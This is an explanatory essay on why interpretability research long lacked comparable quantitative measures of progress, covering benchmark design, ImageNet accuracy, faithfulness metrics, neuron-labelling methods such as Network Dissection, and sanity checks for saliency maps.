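# Why interpretability research long lacked comparable quantitative measures of progress

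## What a comparable measure of progress requires

Interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks produce their outputs. A neural network consists of simple arithmetic units arranged in layers, and an automatic training process sets the strengths of the connections between them. No programmer decides what any one unit is for, so an engineer can read every number inside a network and still not know why it classified one photograph as a dog and another as a wolf.

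Researchers have produced many partial answers to such questions, but until about 2024 they had no good way to tell how much progress those answers represented. One paper might show that a network contained a unit that responds to curves, and a later one might show that a classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them. Both could be correct, but there was no scale for judging whether the later paper was an advance over the earlier one.

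### Neurons, saliency maps and circuits

Much of the older work produced one of three kinds of result: a description of a neuron, a saliency map or a circuit.

A neuron is one unit of a network, and its activation on a given input is a single number. To describe a neuron, a researcher typically runs thousands of images through the network, picks out the ones that activate the neuron most strongly and looks for what they have in common. If nearly all of them show dogs, the researcher calls it a dog neuron. The property that the neuron represents is called a feature. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example that when a language model reads the word "dog", its activations may encode "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". Features and neurons often don't match one to one. A polysemantic neuron responds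 to several unrelated properties, and a feature may correspond to a direction across several neurons, meaning a pattern of activation among them. Sparse autoencoders, a later attempt to address this mismatch, are models that learn to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features drawn from a large set.

A saliency map scores each part of an input by its importance to the network's output. It is usually shown as a heat map over a photograph, or as a list of scored words for a sentence. A map is plausible if it looks right to people, as a map that highlights a dog's face does to most viewers. It is faithful if it accurately reflects what the network does. If a classifier recognises wolves by the snow, a faithful map will highlight the snow, and many viewers will think the map is wrong. They can't tell from the map alone whether the explanation or the model is bad. *From Anecdotal Evidence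 to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) traces the confusion between bad explanations and bad models through much of the literature.

A circuit is a set of components in a network, and the connections between them, that researchers say carries out one behaviour. Rai and colleagues describe a well-known example, the induction circuit, which continues repeated text. Language models read text in fragments called tokens. Suppose a passage contains the name Dursley, split into "D", "urs" and "ley", and "D" later appears again. One component has already recorded that "urs" followed "D". At the new "D", a second component uses that record to raise the probability of "urs" as the next token.

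Researchers test an account like this by intervening on the network. In ablation, they replace a component's activation with zero, an average or another value and see what changes. In activation patching, they copy an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. The search for circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to find the internal steps or algorithm a network uses to compute.

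### Five conditions

Two results are comparable if a reader can put them on one scale and the gap between them means something. That takes five things:

1. The results concern the same object, such as the same network, layer or behaviour.
2. They answer the same question about it. "Which words mattered?" and "which components did the work?" are different questions even when the network is the same.
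3. The metric is valid and reliable.
4. Each result comes with a stated baseline, so that a reader knows what a poor method would have scored. A null baseline is especially useful here: a case with nothing to find, such as an untrained network, on which a method should report nothing.
5. Researchers keep using the measure, for years and across groups.

The terms "valid" and "reliable" come from psychological testing. A metric is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure, and reliable if it gives consistent results. The reliability tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019) treat each input image as a rater of the methods that produce saliency maps. If the metric is reliable, the same method should score best on most images. Reliability is necessary for validity but does not guarantee it, as *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) points out. For example, counting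 the highlighted pixels in a map would give the same answer every time but would not show whether the map was faithful. Validity is harder to establish in interpretability because researchers seldom have ground truth, an independently known correct answer against which to score an explanation.

Researchers usually meet all five conditions at once with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of models, tasks and scoring rules for comparing methods. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces the format to DARPA, the American defence research agency. DARPA had funded AI projects that promised far more than they delivered, and it needed a way to tell whether researchers were making progress. In the late 1980s it settled on concrete problems, public training data and a hidden test set. According to the paper, the modern version for predictive models consists of a prediction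 problem, a standard dataset split into training and evaluation portions, a metric and a public leaderboard.

All this assumes that people agree on which problem to set. A field with no agreed objects of study, methods or standards of evaluation is pre-paradigmatic, a description that goes back to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. Such a field struggles to meet the first two conditions even before anyone computes a number.

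### How ImageNet accuracy met them

Image classification had a measure of this kind from 2010, when the annual ImageNet challenge began. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the rules. Every competing system received the same photographs and had to identify which of 1,000 kinds of object each one showed. People had given each photograph one label in advance, which served as ground truth. After the first year, the organisers kept the test labels secret and scored the entries on their own server. An interpretability benchmark would similarly keep the test fixed while the explanation methods varied.

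The score was top-5 error, the share of photographs whose true label was not among a system's five best guesses. The winning error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012 and 6.7% in 2014. The list of categories changed before 2012, so the cleanest comparison is between 2012 and 2014, when the error fell by a factor of 2.4. Such a score can also influence which methods researchers adopt. In 2012 a deep neural network won with an error of 16.4%, while the runner-up had 26.2%, and the following year the vast majority of entrants used deep networks.

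Baselines were easy to obtain. Anyone could compare a new entry with the previous year's winner or with random guessing, which is wrong 99.5% of the time. There was also a human error rate, although it depended heavily on the annotator. One annotator who had practised on 500 images had an error rate of 5.1% on a sample of 1,500. A second, who had practised on only 100, had an error rate of 12.0% on a smaller sample.

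To check reliability, Russakovsky and colleagues resampled the test images many times and measured how much chance could affect a score. The 2014 winner's error lay between 6.40% and 6.92% with 99.9% confidence, and the runner-up's between 7.05% and 7.60%, so the ranking was not due to the particular images sampled. For a tougher check, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, gathered 10,000 new photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and retested models from a decade of research. Accuracy with a single guess fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the models hardly changed. The model that had scored best dropped from 82.9% to 72.2% and from first place to third, while AlexNet, the 2012 winner, came 64th on both tests.

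ImageNet was weaker on validity. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that the top-5 rule gives full marks to a system that labels a picture of a miniature schnauzer as that breed, a tiger, a pirate, a shovel and a fan, but no marks to one that names two other breeds of schnauzer and the street sign that is also in the picture. They conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which model is better far more securely than claims about how accurate a model is in general. Tracking progress mostly requires knowing which model is better.

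### Two explanations, both "90% faithful"

Suppose two papers each report an explanation that is 90% faithful. Each explanation is a saliency map in the form of a list of the ten words that mattered most to a classifier's decision about a text.

The first paper studies a classifier that sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable. Erasing everything except the ten listed words from a review lowers the probability of "favourable" from 1.00 to 0.90, so 90% of it remains. The second paper studies a classifier that flags urgent hospital notes. Erasing only the ten listed words lowers the probability of "urgent" from 1.00 to 0.10, a loss of 90%.

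The objects differ, plainly. So do the questions, since the film paper asks whether the listed words are enough for the verdict and the hospital paper asks whether the classifier can manage without them. Researchers have formal versions of both ideas, which Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, write out. Let s(x) be the classifier's score for the full text. Then:

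- sufficiency = s(x) − s(listed words only), where lower is better;
- comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(text without the listed words), where higher is better.

The film paper has a sufficiency of 0.10 and the hospital paper a comprehensiveness of 0.90.

Moving both papers to the same classifier would not rescue the comparison. Take a gushing review, several hundred words long, and a list that covers just one of its many compliments. Those words alone might hold the probability at 0.90. Erase them, and the remaining compliments keep it at 0.99. One and the same list is then 90% faithful by the film paper's rule and 1% faithful by the hospital paper's. Nor is this only a matter of rescaling. Shanklin and colleagues show that sufficiency, comprehensiveness and a third formula, infidelity, can each disagree with the others about which of two explanations is more faithful. (Infidelity is the average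 squared gap between the change in score that an explanation predicts and the change that occurs.)

Neither paper reports a score for erasing ten random words. In the gushing review, doing so might well leave the probability at 0.85, in which case the published list would beat chance by five points. In the hospital note, it might lower the probability by only 0.02, and the published list would beat chance by 88 points. If no later paper uses either rule, there will also be no earlier or later figures to compare with these two, so they can't show a trend.

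### Three complaints, and how common each was

Critics of interpretability have complained that its papers report no numbers, that they report numbers nobody can compare, and that even comparable numbers measure the wrong thing. People often treat these complaints as one, but each calls for a different remedy, and some have stronger evidence than others.

The best count of papers without a quantitative evaluation comes from a review by Nauta and colleagues, who treat "interpretability" and "explainable AI" as one field. They searched twelve major computer science conferences from 2014 to 2020 for titles containing words such as "explain" or "interpretable", and found 606 papers. They removed companion papers and irrelevant ones, which left 361, and 312 of those introduced a new method. Of the 312, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples, possibly hand-picked, that look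 reasonable, while 58% included a quantitative evaluation and 22% included a study with human participants.

Nauta and colleagues cite earlier reviews that found less evaluation than they did. One found that only 5% of papers evaluated their method and quantified its relevance. Another found that 21% of 190 studies included any evaluation beyond toy examples. Nauta and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of prestigious venues may explain some of the difference, but the share of papers offering only anecdotal evidence also fell over time within their own sample. By 2020, a substantial but shrinking minority of papers lacked quantitative evaluation.

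The complaint that the numbers were not comparable is better supported. The same review sorts automated evaluations into 29 kinds of test, and even a single kind came in several versions. One popular test deletes parts of the input one at a time, in order of their claimed importance, and records how the output changes. Some papers summarised the result as an average change in the output score, others as the area under a curve, the steepness of the curve or the number of deletions needed to change the decision. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of studies with human participants, found that these also lacked a unified set of evaluation methods and that many used measures of their own design.

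Comparable numbers can also measure the wrong thing in mature fields such as computer vision. *BioBench* (Stevens, 2025) tested 46 vision models on nine ecology tasks, such as identifying species in camera-trap photographs. ImageNet accuracy explained only 34% of the variation in their scores on these tasks. When two models both scored above 75% on ImageNet, the one with the higher ImageNet score did worse on the ecology tasks about 30% of the time.

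Interpretability research had its own form of this fault even before it had comparable measures. In the review by Nauta and colleagues, 73 papers measured only one property of their explanations, often agreement with what people already believed. Such agreement shows that an explanation is plausible but doesn't establish that it is faithful to the model.

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found a mismatch in the other direction in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. Of 18,254 papers, they identified 128, or 0.7%, that tested explanations on people. That percentage is a minimum, because they read only the 253 papers whose titles or abstracts contained phrases like "user evaluation"; the 22% in the conference review shows how much that filter can miss. More importantly, almost all the papers they read that proposed a method and had no participants reported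 algorithmic performance, which cannot show whether anybody understood the explanation.

In February 2023, Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, searched the papers accepted at NeurIPS 2021, the largest AI conference, for titles containing the word "interpretability". He found four and judged that none had evaluated its technique in a way an engineer would find compelling. The first, on the influence of individual training examples, used no baselines and relied partly on showing examples that looked alike. The second proposed a formal language for stating properties of models, but its experiments only timed queries on decision trees. The third, on speeding up an image model, described its saliency maps as obviously better than rival ones, based on how they looked. The fourth scored its saliency maps numerically but compared them only with a random baseline, not with any earlier method.

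Casper objected mainly that none of the four papers connected its method to a practical use, which is closest to the complaint about measuring the wrong thing. Casper also objected to researchers choosing their own metrics. Four papers from one conference in one year are very weak evidence about the field. Even if half of all interpretability papers met Casper's standard, four chosen at random would all fail it about one time in sixteen. The standard was also one person's, and it was demanding. The paper on formal languages, for example, was theoretical and was never meant to supply a tool.

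None of the four described a neuron or a circuit. The conference review does not make up for this, since most of the methods in it explain single predictions, and it covers papers only up to 2020, the year of a paper that Rai and colleagues count among the earliest in mechanistic interpretability. The percentages therefore give a fair picture of saliency maps and similar methods, but not of research on neurons and circuits.

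## Neuron studies: what counted as understanding a neuron

The conference review covers little work on neurons, so the evidence has to come from the neuron studies themselves. Most of these studies followed the same routine, which ended with a researcher naming the neuron.

### From activations to a name

Researchers typically start with the inputs that activate the neuron most. If these are all photographs of dogs, the neuron might be responding to fur, collars or lawns, and the photographs alone can't show which.

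Feature visualisation, the next step, helps to separate them. A program starts from an arbitrary image, works out how a small change to each pixel would alter the neuron's activation a(x), and changes the image so that a(x) rises. It repeats this many times in search of

x* = argmax a(x),

the image x that activates the neuron most. If the result is covered in fur and has no collar or lawn, fur is the better guess. Changing pixels freely tends to produce noise that nobody can read, so researchers add constraints. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, used a second network that generates realistic images and searched among its outputs. Some of the realism then comes from the generator and not from the network under study.

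Finally, the researcher looks at both sets of images and names what they have in common. Gale and colleagues ran what they describe as the first quantitative test of how often other people see it too. They generated 100 images for each of 3,299 neurons in AlexNet and asked volunteers whether the images for a given neuron had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of the viewers said yes for 4.3% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer and 3.1% of those in the layer after it. For the output neurons, each of which stands for one category by design, the figure was 59.3%. But volunteers had to answer no if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture, so a perfect curve detector would have counted as uninterpretable.

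### Seven arguments for curve detectors

Curve detectors are the best-known case of researchers going well beyond this routine. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues studied a family of neurons in an early layer of the image classifier InceptionV1. Each neuron responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels in one orientation. The paper gives seven arguments that these neurons detect curves.

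| Argument | What the researchers did | What it yields |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation | Synthesised images that maximise the activation | Pictures of curves |
| Dataset examples | Collected photographs that activate the neuron strongly or moderately | Pictures, with better curves at stronger activations |
| Synthetic examples | Drew curves with varying orientation, curvature and background | Numbers: an activation for each drawing |
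| Joint tuning | Rotated photographs until one detector fell silent and the next took over | Numbers: an activation at each angle |
| Feature implementation | Inspected the connection strengths leading into the neuron | A reading of the algorithm |
| Feature use | Inspected which later neurons draw on it | A list of features such as circles and spirals |
| Handwritten circuit | Set the connections by hand to detect curves | A working imitation of the original |

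The seven arguments make a convincing case that these neurons detect curves, and Olah and colleagues considered it up to the standards of neuroscience. They are much less useful for comparing how well different neurons are understood. Only two of them yield measurements directly, and those are activations at various angles. The same essay describes a neuron that detects dogs' heads, for which the equivalent test uses a three-dimensional model of a head seen from different sides. The results of the two tests can't be converted to a common scale. There is also no rule for combining the seven arguments, so making eight for a wheel detector would not show that it was better understood. Nor is there a record of how well a wrong explanation would do on them.

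The seventh argument came closest to providing a score. A researcher could correlate the activations of the handmade detector with those of the original, and do the same for any neuron somebody claimed to understand. *Zoom In* describes the comparison in words, saying that the handmade weights "significantly mimic" the original. Another useful number would have been the share of a neuron's activity that curves account for. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that something else might occasionally activate the neurons, and that many of the smaller connections had no known role.

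The lack of a score matters most when interpretations conflict. *Zoom In* also describes a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues considered whether cats and cars might share some subtle feature, but decided from the feature visualisation that they did not. Six years later Nick Cammarata, a co-author of the essay, looked at the network again and concluded that the neuron responds to a V shape found in both, according to a *MIT Technology Review* article summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026). Because the first interpretation had no score, there was no quantitative way to show that the second improved on it.

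### Network Dissection and its fixed list

A method that gave every neuron a number had existed since 2017. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, assembled a set of images called Broden, with labels for 1,197 concepts: scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. For most concepts the labels mark exactly which pixels belong to them. The method then has four steps:

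1. Run every image through the network and record where in each image the neuron is active.
2. Keep only the strongest 0.5% of those activations. The places where they occur form the neuron's region.
3. For each concept, compute the intersection over union, IoU = (pixels in both the neuron's region and the concept's) ÷ (pixels in either), with both counts taken over the whole dataset.
4. Give the neuron the label of its best-matching concept, and count it as a detector if the IoU exceeds 0.04.

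A layer's score is the number of different concepts for which it has a detector.

A neuron can pass the threshold with little overlap. If its region and the dogs in the images each cover 1,000 pixels, 77 shared pixels are enough, because 77 ÷ 1,923 is just over 0.04. But large concepts can't produce high scores, because the second step limits a neuron's region to about 0.5% of the images. If a concept fills 10% of them, even a region entirely inside it scores only about 0.05. Bau and colleagues found that moving the threshold changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks, which was ResNet, VGG, GoogLeNet, AlexNet from most detectors to fewest.

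In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) also checked the automatic labels against human judgement. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, raters confirmed a human description for 194 of the 256 neurons: 114 for objects, 23 for textures, 21 for scenes, 16 for parts, 12 for colours and 8 for materials. Raters accepted the automatic label for 71% of the 194, compared with 91% for labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% for automatic labels and 82% for human ones.

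This method meets more of the conditions for a comparable measure than anything else in the early work on neurons. Other researchers used it, and *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) kept both the 0.5% cut and the 0.04 threshold, but the method did not become a common scale.

The main reason is that a neuron's score depends on which concepts Broden includes. As Bau and colleagues acknowledged, a neuron that matches a missing concept scores badly however clear its meaning is. Broden covers scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, but not curves at a given angle, so curve detectors, the best-documented neurons in the field, could be scored as uninterpretable. In one case, people described a neuron as responding to horizontal lines, while the method labelled it "crosswalk". *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human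 Concepts* (2023) also points out that only about a quarter of Broden's concepts matched any neuron, and that few neurons passed the 4% threshold even in ResNet. Because the method needs labelled pixels, nobody could apply it to a language model unchanged.

The settings also changed. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) kept the strongest 1% of activations instead of the 0.5% used in 2017, tested 1,825 concepts, and had a computer vision model mark them in the images. They found detectors for 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours among 512 neurons in VGG-16. Those 93 concepts can't be compared with the 2017 counts, even though some of the same researchers produced both.

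Layer size also complicated comparisons between networks. Among those Zhou and colleagues studied, ResNet had the most detectors, but VGG had the most per neuron. The researchers preferred the plain count because it reflects the range of concepts a network has learned. When they tripled the width of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the count rose but accuracy barely changed.

Another complaint, raised in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, was that a neuron's overlap with a concept doesn't show what the neuron does for the network. The 2020 study had already partly answered this. VGG-16 could tell ski resorts from other scenes 81.4% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Zeroing four neurons that detected snow, mountains, houses and trees cut this to 64.0%. Removing 20 neurons cut it to 53.5%, while accuracy across all scenes hardly changed. That is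 good evidence that the neurons matter, but it comes from a separate measurement, not from the overlap score.

The same neuron could score very differently on different measures. Gale and colleagues examined an AlexNet neuron that looks like a detector for Monarch butterflies. Of the 60 photographs that activated it most, 59 showed Monarchs, a precision of 0.98. An earlier study had counted any neuron with a precision above 0.75 as an object detector. The neuron also scored 0.92 on class selectivity, which is the difference between its average activation on one class and its average on everything else, divided by the sum of the two averages. But the dataset held 1,241 photographs of Monarchs, so those 59 were 5% of them, and 72 other Monarch photographs did not activate the neuron. At the activation threshold that best separated Monarchs from other images, more than 99% of the images above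 the threshold showed something else.

That last figure is a strict measure because monarchs were rare, making up 1,241 of 721,536 photographs. A detector that caught every one of them and wrongly responded to just 1% of the rest would still be wrong about 85% of the time it fired. Even so, a reader who saw only one of these scores would get a quite different idea of the neuron depending on which one it was. Network Dissection did no better in this comparison. Gale and colleagues took the neurons with the highest overlap scores for "bus" in three networks, and found that none reached a precision of 0.75 and one scored zero.

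### A meaning that changed with the dataset

These methods all depend on which inputs the researcher uses. An experiment on BERT, a language model that turns a sentence into 768 numbers, showed how much that choice matters. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) treated each of those numbers as a neuron. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, the top ones described historical events and began with a date. Among sentences from novels, they described people producing a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

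To find out whether this was a fluke, the researchers took 624,712 sentences from four datasets and showed annotators sets of ten. Some sets contained the sentences that most activated a neuron, some contained the top sentences for a random direction (an arbitrary mixture of all 768 numbers), and others were drawn at random. The annotators knew the dataset but not whether a set was random. Two people judged each set, and both found a pattern for 80% of the 25 neurons, 82% of the 33 random directions and 14% of the 29 random sets.

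People saw patterns far more often in the top sentences than in random ones, so the usual method passed a sensible baseline test. But each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average across the four datasets. A researcher who stopped at the baseline test would have missed this and reported that most of the neurons had a meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the differing patterns mostly to how BERT arranges sentences. Sentences on similar topics lie close together, so the ten most extreme ones in almost any direction tend to be neighbours with something in common. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so changing the dataset changes the neighbours. The annotators added some noise, since the most generous found almost three times as many patterns per set as the strictest.

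The result for random directions in BERT seems to conflict with Network Dissection. In that 2017 study, Bau and colleagues replaced AlexNet's 256 neurons with random mixtures of them, without changing what the network could do, and the number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Single neurons were therefore far more meaningful than random directions in AlexNet, but no more meaningful in BERT. The two networks may differ in this way, or the discrepancy may come from the methods, since one study measured overlap with labelled pixels and the other asked people to read sentences. Nobody had run both networks through the same test.

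### A rubric for one study

Another weakness of the routine is that a neuron may seem to have one meaning in its top examples but respond to many unrelated things at lower activations. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, addressed this by drawing examples evenly from the whole range of activations when they compared the neurons of a small, one-layer language model with the features found by a sparse autoencoder.

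One of the researchers then scored the examples blind. The rubric covered how confident the rater was in an explanation, how well it fitted the activations, how well it fitted the effect on the model's next token, and how specific it was. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. The median feature scored 12 out of 14.

The comparison is fair within the study because both sides used the same model, rater and rubric, but the scores are hard to use outside it. With only one rater, the study could not show whether another person would have given the same scores, and the researchers described their threshold for "quite interpretable", a score above 8, as very subjective. The labour involved also limited the sample to 162 features and neurons. The researchers explained that they trusted no metric more than human judgement.

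One of the automatic tests they added suggests a smaller gap. Claude, Anthropic's language model, read a description of a feature or neuron and predicted which tokens it would make more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing, so the neuron descriptions had some predictive value.

Two years later, researchers still had not agreed on a replacement. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) mentions the lack of a metric for evaluating sparse autoencoders neuron by neuron, and proposes one based on how similar the inputs that strongly activate a neuron are to each other.

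### How many neurons are legible?

By then much of the field had abandoned neurons for sparse autoencoders. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that the case against neurons rested partly on a poor comparison. Each layer of a language model computes its neurons' activations, then mixes them into an output. Earlier work on circuits had compared features with this mixed output. Arora and colleagues used the activations themselves and found circuits about 100 times smaller.

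Their test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta. Given "The parents", the model should favour "are" over "is", and the margin m by which it does so measures the behaviour. Arora and colleagues ranked the neurons by their estimated influence on m, kept the top few as the circuit and fixed all the others at their average activation. Then:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit working − m with nothing working) ÷ (m for the full model − m with nothing working).

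A score of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the model's preference. Completeness uses the same formula with the circuit switched off and everything else left on, and should be 0. Circuits of about 200 neurons came close to the ideal score on both measures, averaged over four kinds of sentence. With a better method for ranking neurons, the circuits needed to be no larger than those built from sparse autoencoder features.

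The two studies measured different things, so this result does not reverse the 2023 one. Anthropic's rater judged how readable individual neurons were, while Arora and colleagues counted how many neurons it takes to reproduce a behaviour. Even a small set of neurons can be hard to understand. Arora and colleagues also acknowledge that their circuits contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. When they asked a version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, their method picked out 257 neurons, and they selected by hand 23 that had meaningful descriptions.

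In October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata, who now works at the AI company Goodfire, estimated from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots. (A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and each direction counts as a pole.) It estimated that about 7% have two related jobs and about 2–4% are not yet understood.

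In 2023, by contrast, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. That figure appears to come from the language model GPT-2. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, reports that GPT-4, a later model, wrote short explanations of GPT-2's 307,000 neurons, and that 5,203 of the explanations captured more than half of the variation in their neuron's activation.

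The rise from 1.7% to 90% in three years probably reflects some real progress, but nobody can say how much, because the model, the method and the definition of success all changed at once. Cammarata credits both better tools and modern models. Running the 2026 audit on GPT-2, or the 2023 test on Qwen3-32B, would begin to separate the effects of the two.

Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% estimate is rough, because it depends on how weak an activation one includes and on what counts as one thing. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could count as one thing or several. The same ambiguity arises with a neuron that responds to closely related idioms in two languages. Counting only strong activations, he estimates from small samples that closer to 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures. He considers a single score unimportant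 and kept the estimate in the essay because early reviewers felt lost without one.

A companion study has firmer measurements. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents describe neurons in a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and tested what the descriptions could predict. Given a description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since random text seldom resembles the description. In a harder test, they switched the neuron off and substituted activations predicted from the description. At high activations, this reversed 73% of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off. They still found some neurons with several unrelated meanings.

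The old worry about datasets has come back too. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to both Goodfire texts, the pseudonymous testingthewaters (2026) argues that how interpretable a model looks depends on the prompts one studies. One purpose of interpretability research is to anticipate what models will do in unfamiliar situations, where a description that fits ordinary text may not hold.

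Other critics were blunter. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Hilton's figure need not contradict Cammarata's 90%, because someone could know the main function of nearly every neuron and still have almost no idea how billions of connections between them produce an answer.

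## Saliency maps: convincing pictures and metrics that disagree

To make a saliency map, researchers treat the whole network as one function from an image to a score and work out which pixels the score depends on, without having to understand any individual neuron. Maps should be easier to compare than descriptions of neurons, because every method produces one number per pixel and a researcher can run ten methods on the same prediction by the same network. But for years people judged the maps by eye, and when they turned to metrics, different metrics ranked the methods differently.

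### From a gradient to a heat map

The simplest method uses the gradient. Let s(x) be the score that a network gives to the class "dog" for an image x. For each pixel i, the method computes

map(i) = ∂s(x) / ∂x(i),

which is the rate at which the score would change if someone made that pixel slightly brighter. This takes one backward pass through the network, using the same procedure that adjusts the connections during training. Pixels with large gradients show up brightly on the map.

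A gradient measures sensitivity, which is only one kind of importance. Suppose a toy classifier computes the score 3a + 0.5b from two inputs, a = 0.1 and b = 0.9. The gradients are 3 and 0.5, so a looks six times as important as b. A popular variant, gradient × input, multiplies each gradient by its input. That gives 0.3 for a and 0.45 for b, so b looks more important. Both maps are correct, because the score is more sensitive to a, but b contributed more of the total of 0.75.

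Other variants try to fix particular weaknesses. When a classifier is almost certain, small edits to the image barely change the score, so the gradient can be tiny even for pixels that matter. Integrated gradients addresses this by averaging the gradient over a series of images from a blank one to the real one, then multiplying by the difference between the two. SmoothGrad averages the maps of several noisy copies of the image. GradCAM uses the last convolutional layer to produce a coarse map of regions. Guided backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero on the way back through the network, which tends to give crisp, attractive outlines.

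These methods often produce different maps for the same prediction. Researchers had no correct map to compare them with, since they were still trying to find out the network's real reasons, so they judged the maps by eye. A map that outlined the dog in a photo seemed better than one with scattered dots. According to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), visual appeal often guided the design of new methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) makes the same complaint about guided backpropagation, whose maps look better than plain gradient maps but are not better in any clear sense.

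### Maps of networks that have learned nothing

Adebayo and colleagues devised a test that doesn't require knowing what the correct map looks like. If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is erased. They took Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and replaced its weights (the strengths of its connections) with random numbers, working backwards from the output in 17 steps until no trained weights remained. The fully randomised network served as a null baseline. After each step they made the maps again and measured how similar they were to the originals. They also tested smaller networks trained on pictures of handwritten digits (MNIST) and of clothes.

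Plain gradients and GradCAM passed because their maps changed. Guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM, which multiplies a GradCAM map by a guided backpropagation map, failed because their maps stayed the same however much of the network the researchers randomised. In one example, the guided backpropagation map for a network that estimated children's ages from bone X-rays was virtually indistinguishable from the map for a network of the same design with random weights.

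Whether integrated gradients and gradient × input pass the randomisation test depends on how one scores it. Both multiply a gradient by the image or something close to it, so the shape of a bird remained visible in their maps after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of the network. The researchers compared these maps with the originals using rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps put the pixels in the same order of importance and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The maps still resembled the originals when the researchers ignored whether a pixel counted for or against the class, but once they took that sign into account, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers.

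In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. On new images, such a network does no better than chance. If its maps look like those of a network trained on the correct labels, they can't explain the relationship between images and labels. Plain gradient and GradCAM maps again changed. Guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat this time, but they still highlighted most of the digit and could easily have seemed reasonable to a person looking at them.

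For comparison, the researchers ran an edge detector, an old image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. It uses no network and no training data, yet its output looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation. Part of the reason is that convolutional networks apply the same small filters all over an image. Adebayo and colleagues worked through a tiny network with a single 3 × 3 filter. In that network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on whether the filter is active at each of the nine positions around it. Across a clear sky, the filter is in the same state everywhere, so every pixel has the same gradient. At the edge of a roof, the filter's state changes from one position to the next, and so the gradient changes too. Edges therefore show up in the map even when the filter is random. A map that only traces edges will still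 outline a dog in the photo, so a viewer may take it as evidence that the network relied on the dog.

This is strong evidence against judging maps by eye. The tests are less useful for measuring progress because they can only rule methods out. A map that passes depends on the network in some way, but it may still not be faithful.

### Two replies

Yona and Greenfeld argued that a saliency method can fail a test comparing its maps for trained and random networks even when it works correctly. An MNIST image contains only a white digit on a black background. Both networks respond to the digit, so a correct map for either should highlight it, and the two maps would be nearly identical. Yona and Greenfeld suspected that ImageNet photographs could have a similar effect, since many show a single object in the centre.

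They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network must ignore part of the picture. In one, each image joined two small photographs, one from a group of categories that included espresso and acorns and the other from a group that included baboons and payphones. The label always came from the espresso group. Given an image of an espresso and a baboon, a network trained on this task should use the espresso and ignore the baboon, while a random network should favour neither. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network and both halves for the random one, and plain gradients did the same. Guided backpropagation had failed the original test, but it passed this one, where the researchers knew roughly what a correct map should look like.

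Yona and Greenfeld compared only two methods and supported their conclusion with example maps that readers have to judge by eye. Their result also doesn't help the doctor, who has an ordinary X-ray and can't redesign the task.

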